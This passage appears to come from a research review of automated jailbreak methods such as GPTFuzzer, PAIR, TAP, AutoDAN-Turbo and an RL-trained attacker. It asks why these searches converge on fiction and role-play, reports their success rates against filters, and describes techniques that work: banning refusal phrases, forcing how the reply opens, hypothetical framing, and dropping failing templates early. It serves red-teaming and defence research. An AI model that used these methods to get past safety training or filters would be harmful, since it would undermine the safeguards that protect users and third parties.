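Yu and colleagues' seed selection did little to change this mix. They wanted templates that work with any request and need only one turn. They excluded a type that splits the request between two characters, because someone has to adapt it by hand each time. They also rewrote multi-turn templates to fit a single turn.

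GPTFuzzer's output therefore provides little evidence about whether a search would find role-play on its own. It could have shown whether role-play survives selection better than other approaches, but Yu and colleagues did not sort the successful templates by type. Even then, the comparison would have been weak because so few seeds used anything other than role-play.

### Later fuzzers

LLM-Fuzzer used the same 77 seeds on 100 harder requests, for which no seed could jailbreak GPT-3.5 or Llama-2. With up to 500 queries per request, it succeeded on an average of 97 requests for GPT-3.5 and 90 for Llama-2, at five or six cents each. Its templates transferred poorly to Gemini, then a new model.

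Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *TurboFuzzLLM* that GPTFuzzer was much less effective on newer models when queries were limited. With 4,000 queries for 200 requests, it got GPT-4o to comply with 28% of the requests and GPT-4 Turbo with 58%. GPTFuzzer tries every template on every request, so it could try only about 20 templates. Goel and colleagues also noticed that its templates kept succeeding on the same easy requests.

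Their own version reached 98% and 100% with the same number of queries. The most important improvement was abandoning a template early if it kept failing. Without that rule, the success rate on GPT-4o fell to 31%. A fixed instruction ruling out the usual refusal phrases also helped, and the rate was 69% without it. That instruction involves no story or character, though the AIM persona's ban on refusing works in a similar way.

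Two other successors replaced the human-written seeds. Gohil (2025), in *JBFuzz*, argues that developers have often already defended against known templates. He wrote new ones that keep the "fundamental themes" of past successes. He then varied them by swapping in synonyms, which takes far less time than asking a language model for a rewrite. JBFuzz succeeded for 99% of requests on average across nine models, using about seven queries per request.

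*PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further and started with an empty seed pool. According to Promptfoo's *Automated LLM Fuzz Jailbreak*, an entry in an online catalogue of attacks, the method can still introduce role-play during the search, as one of three possible changes along with adding context and expanding the text.

### How the attacks fare against filters

Reliance on known templates also makes a fuzzer's prompts easier to block. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 requests and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They then added eight defences, first separately and then all together. These are the average success rates for GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP under some of them:

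| Defence | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 64% | 65% |
| Perplexity filter | 58% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18% | 33% | 38% |
| Prompt-Guard | 1% | 56% | 59% |
| All eight | 0% | 16% | 19% |

The perplexity filter had no effect because all three methods produce readable prompts. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, almost completely stopped GPTFuzzer but barely affected PAIR and TAP. It also reduced the success rates of AIM and two other hand-written jailbreaks to zero. Chu and colleagues conclude that attacks built on a fixed set of seeds produce similar prompts that differ from ordinary ones, so a filter can easily recognise them.

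Some models also seem to have learned to recognise these templates. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the requests when Chu and colleagues asked directly, but 31% and 25% with GPTFuzzer's templates, so the templates apparently made these models more likely to refuse. With PAIR and TAP, the rates were slightly above the direct rate, at 41% to 47%.

The direct rate was high, averaging 42% over the nine models, because the set includes requests that models rarely refuse, such as ones about political campaigning. PAIR and TAP therefore added less than their headline figures, and some of their remaining successes under all eight defences may also have been on mild requests.

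PAIR and TAP prompts often use stories and personas too, yet most of them got past Prompt-Guard. The filter therefore probably reacts more to the wording and structure of familiar templates than to fiction or role-play in general.

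## Why the searches arrive at fiction and role-play

Four explanations could account for the stories and characters in these prompts, and all four can be true at once. The designers of the searches may have supplied the stories and characters, or chat models may be especially vulnerable to them. The rules of the searches may leave few other options. A search may also keep reusing an approach once it has worked.

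### What the designers supplied

GPTFuzzer is the simplest case, because about 90% of its seeds already used a persona. PAIR's and TAP's instructions recommended role-play and gave examples of it. When Chao and colleagues deleted the example prompts from PAIR's instructions and ran Mixtral against Vicuna again, the success rate fell from 93% to 76%, and the prompts became more direct and less creative. The same pairing scored 88% in the main experiment, so runs may differ by about five points, but chance is unlikely to explain a 17-point drop.

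Mehrotra and colleagues ran a similar test on TAP, removing both the examples and the attacker's notes on its earlier attempts. The success rate on GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 84% to 82%, a difference of one request in 50, but the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35. TAP may depend less on the examples because it tries several rewrites at every step.

In both tests the instructions still recommended role-play, so the results don't show whether these attackers would have used it without the recommendation.

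### Whether chat models are weak to role-play

PAIR's three sets of instructions allow a rough comparison of strategies. On Vicuna, the role-playing set found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks, and authority endorsement was usually the least effective. Several sets can succeed on the same request, so the other two may have found many of the same jailbreaks, but they added only six.

This comparison favours role-play, because the role-playing set also tells the attacker to disguise sensitive words, try creative approaches and use emotional manipulation if necessary. The authority set only recommends citing authorities. Vicuna is also an easy target, so the result only shows which set of instructions works best on a model with little resistance. A general weakness to role-play should also appear on harder targets such as Llama-2 and Claude, but PAIR almost always failed on those models with the same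 instructions.

The three labels also overlap. In one published example, the attacker had instructions to persuade GPT-4 by logical appeal. Its prompt made an argument and ended by calling the request hypothetical, and GPT-4 presented its answer as a thought experiment. This is fictional framing, but it counts as a success for logical appeal. One example in the authority set similarly asks for a "theoretical understanding" of a crime. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the attacker's instructions than about the framings that reached the target.

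Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offer a theory of why such prompts work in *Jailbroken*. They describe two ways in which safety training fails:

- **Competing objectives:** A prompt can set a model's training to refuse against its habits of following instructions and continuing text plausibly, for example by demanding that the reply begin with an agreeing phrase.
- **Mismatched generalisation:** Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model's original training. The model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never included, such as Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits.

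Wei and colleagues attribute DAN's success to competing objectives because the prompt gives the model detailed instructions for playing a character. Fictional framing could also fit their second type of failure, mismatched generalization, because models learn from a lot of fiction about crime, while safety training may consist mostly of plain requests.

The theory explains how role-play can work, but it isn't specific to role-play, because encoded text and forced openings exploit the same two failures. Developers can also train a model against role-play specifically. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented in the role-play templates from JailbreakChat, but other kinds of jailbreak still worked on it. A model's weakness to role-play therefore depends on what its safety training covered.

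A published TAP search shows how refusals can steer an attacker towards fiction. The goal was a letter making false accusations against an employee. GPT-4-Turbo refused two prompts and recommended the proper channels for complaints. The attacker wrote that the target kept treating the matter as real, and produced a prompt to continue an imaginary story. GPT-4-Turbo complied, but wrote a scene about delivering the letter. Another prompt in the same search had no story and requested an urgent message to human resources. GPT-4-Turbo drafted that message, which came closer to the goal than the scene did, although it described the allegations as unfounded.

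### What the search rules leave open

PAIR and TAP restrict what the attacker can change. The judge gives its top score only to a reply that answers the original request, so asking a milder question doesn't help, and TAP also discards prompts that drift off topic. The attacker writes ordinary language, which in practice rules out gibberish like GCG's. The target sees each prompt without any earlier conversation, so the attacker can't build up to the request over several turns. The attacker is mostly left to vary the context of the request, such as who is asking, why, and what form the answer should take.

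A story fits these rules well because it can supply a speaker, a purpose and a form at once, and the attacker can vary it in many ways without changing the request inside. TAP's check for whether a prompt is on topic doesn't take the story into account.

But the rules equally allow an invented research project, a cited authority or a request for a translation. They explain why the attacker changes the context, but not why it would choose fiction.

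### Repeating what works

How much a method repeats what worked depends on what it keeps. PAIR stops at its first success and starts the next request with an empty history, so a successful prompt never influences a later one. TAP also keeps nothing between requests, but within a request it builds on the highest-scoring prompts, so a story that partly works will produce many variants. GPTFuzzer keeps every successful template and can change it again later. Repetition therefore helps most to explain why GPTFuzzer arrives at fiction and role-play, and least to explain why PAIR does. Jailbreaks that had already worked for people may still have influenced PAIR through its designers' examples or the attacker model's training data.

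*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) measures how varied PAIR's prompts are. Its own method, WildTeaming, collects tactics from real chatbot conversations and gives the attacker a random selection for each prompt. On Vicuna-7B, both methods found at least one jailbreak for more than 90% of 159 requests. The paper also measures how often each method found a set number of clearly different jailbreaks for the same request in 30 attempts. Averaged over the five counts, from one to five, the success rate was 88% for WildTeaming and 60% for PAIR. WildTeaming's advantage may come mainly from its instructions, because it receives new tactics for every prompt while PAIR works from the same short list.

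PAIR's prompts were also less varied than hand-written ones. In the same study, GPT-4 identified 162 distinct tactics in 400 PAIR prompts and 149 in 398 TAP prompts, compared with 510 in 666 prompts from a collection of hand-written jailbreaks. The larger number of hand-written prompts can explain only part of that gap.

Training an attacker on its own successes can further narrow the range of prompts it writes. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Gemma 3 27B to prefer prompts that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B over ones that had failed. Gemma's average success rate rose from 21% to 56%, but the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts fell from 196 to 182. When they removed near-duplicates from the examples and repeated the training, the number of topics rose to 346 and the success rate was still 53%, so the loss of variety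 is avoidable, at least for topics.

### Attackers with less guidance

If fiction is a weak point that any search will find, it should appear even when nobody suggests it. The basic version of Jailbreak-Zero gives the attacker a request or a safety policy but no strategies. The attacker writes 1,000 prompts in one go, and the 30 that work best on two small open models are tried on the target model. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of requests on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 39% and 3% for PAIR. An attacker can therefore succeed without being told to use role-play. But Hu and colleagues measured variety by topic, so their figures don't show how many of the prompts used fiction.

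*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that develops its own strategies. It starts with an empty strategy library and may try any approach. A second language model then compares pairs of its prompts, identifies what the higher-scoring one did better, and saves this as a named strategy. Each entry also records the target's reply before the improvement. When a target later gives a similar reply, the attacker receives the strategies that raised the score most in that situation. If none of them helped much, the attacker is instructed to try something else.

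With Gemma 7B as the attacker, the library grew to 73 strategies. Liu and colleagues' main example combines expert testimony with reports from satisfied users and involves no story or character. This example shows that an unguided search can find effective approaches other than fiction, though not how common fiction was in the library. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the method succeeded on 58% of requests on average across eight targets, compared with 26% for TAP and 23% for PAIR. Adding seven human-designed strategies raised its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%, so people had thought of useful approaches that the search had missed.

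Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Each held ten-turn conversations with nine targets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the four attackers, labelled the tactics in every attacker message:

| Tactic | Share of attacker messages |
|---|---|
| Flattery or building rapport | 85% |
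| Educational or research context | 69% |
| Hypothetical situation | 66% |
| Dense technical jargon | 44% |

The instructions listed the first three tactics, along with role-play, so the popularity of hypothetical situations doesn't show that the attackers discovered them independently. Hagendorff and colleagues remark that the attackers added little to the list. One exception is technical jargon, which the instructions did not mention. The shares cover all messages, including those that failed, so they measure how often the attackers tried each tactic, not how often it worked.

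### An attacker trained without suggestions

The most direct evidence comes from *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), in which the open model Qwen2.5-14B was trained to attack Phi-4-mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. The instructions gave the attacker a request and described the task as an authorised safety evaluation, but included no strategies or examples.

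For each training update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 AdvBench requests. A classifier judged the target's replies, and reinforcement learning made successful prompts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. After every two updates, Tava also trained the target to refuse prompts that had just worked. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

Let $r_i$ be 1 if prompt $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training signal for that prompt is

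$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \eta},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the results for the 16 prompts, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If only two of the 16 succeed, each success gets a signal of about 2.6. If 14 succeed, each gets only about 0.4. The attacker therefore learns most from the first prompts that work on a difficult request, and it gets no reward for finding a different approach.

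Tava sorted the successful prompts into seven types. "Hypothetical framing" matches fictional framing as defined earlier, and "role play" means a persona that behaves differently from the usual assistant. These are the combined results for the three runs:

| Type | Before training (20 successes) | First three updates (541) | Last three updates (5,616) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 0% | 14% | 63% |
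| Change of format, such as a translation or list | 65% | 53% | 16% |
| Telling the target to ignore its rules | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Role play | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Disguised wording | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Claims of authority | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Fictional framing thus became the most common type of success even though nobody had suggested it, while role-play never exceeded about 9% at any update. If the 2023 searches had worked the same way, they might have found stories by themselves, but most of their personas would have come from their designers.

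The three runs differed considerably, though they used the same models and instructions:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing, first update | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Hypothetical framing, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |
| Change of format, first update | 54% | 70% | 59% |
| Change of format, last update | 9% | 25% | 19% |

Hypothetical framing took a lasting lead at the seventh update in run 1, but only at the 17th and 18th in the other two runs. In run 3's final mixture, harmless-looking backstories made up 30% and were almost as common as fiction. The attacker moved towards fiction in every run, but how far it moved seems to depend partly on chance.

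Tava measured variety as the average difference in meaning between prompts for the same request. By the final check, it had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original value in all three runs. The attacker's prompts had also grown longer, and longer prompts tend to resemble each other more. Among prompts of similar length, it had fallen to between 68% and 72%. In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. By the end, the attacker's first prompt for a request worked on the original target 58% to 81% of the time, compared with at most 4% before training.

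The rise of fiction is hard to interpret for several reasons. The target was learning to refuse whatever had just worked, so it may have learned to resist format changes first, leaving fiction as the easier route. Tava did not train an attacker against a fixed target, which would have tested this. The classifier may also have been more likely to count harmful content as a success when it appeared inside a story. The shares cover only successful prompts, so they don't show whether the attacker wrote more fiction or its fiction worked more often.

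The count of role-play prompts may be too low. A program gave each prompt the one label whose description was closest in meaning, even when the prompt combined several techniques, and no person checked the labels. The program could easily have labeled a prompt about a character in a story as hypothetical framing instead of role-play.

The attacker may also have learned fictional framing from people. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, when jailbreaks had been circulating online for well over a year, so its training data may have included some of them. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened a technique the model had already picked up.

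### What else the prompts contain

A successful prompt that includes a character may have worked because of something else in it. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found an average of between four and five tactics in each PAIR or TAP prompt. The hand-written AIM template also includes a character, but much of its success came from its ban on refusing.

One likely candidate is the opening of the reply. PAIR's and TAP's instructions give the attacker the words that the target's answer should ideally begin with, and TAP's word-game example includes an order for the target to start that way. Wei and colleagues treat forcing the opening as a separate jailbreak technique, and it needs no story or character.

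WildTeaming requires every prompt to include a similar tactic, which it calls a "seed leading sentence". In a test on Vicuna-7B, dropping this requirement barely changed the chance of finding at least one jailbreak, which fell from 95% to 93%, but it lowered the average rate for finding one to five different jailbreaks from 87% to 81%.

A comparable test of PAIR or TAP would keep the stories and remove the instruction about the opening. The experiments in both papers left out examples and notes but always kept that instruction, so the opening may account for some of the success credited to role-play.
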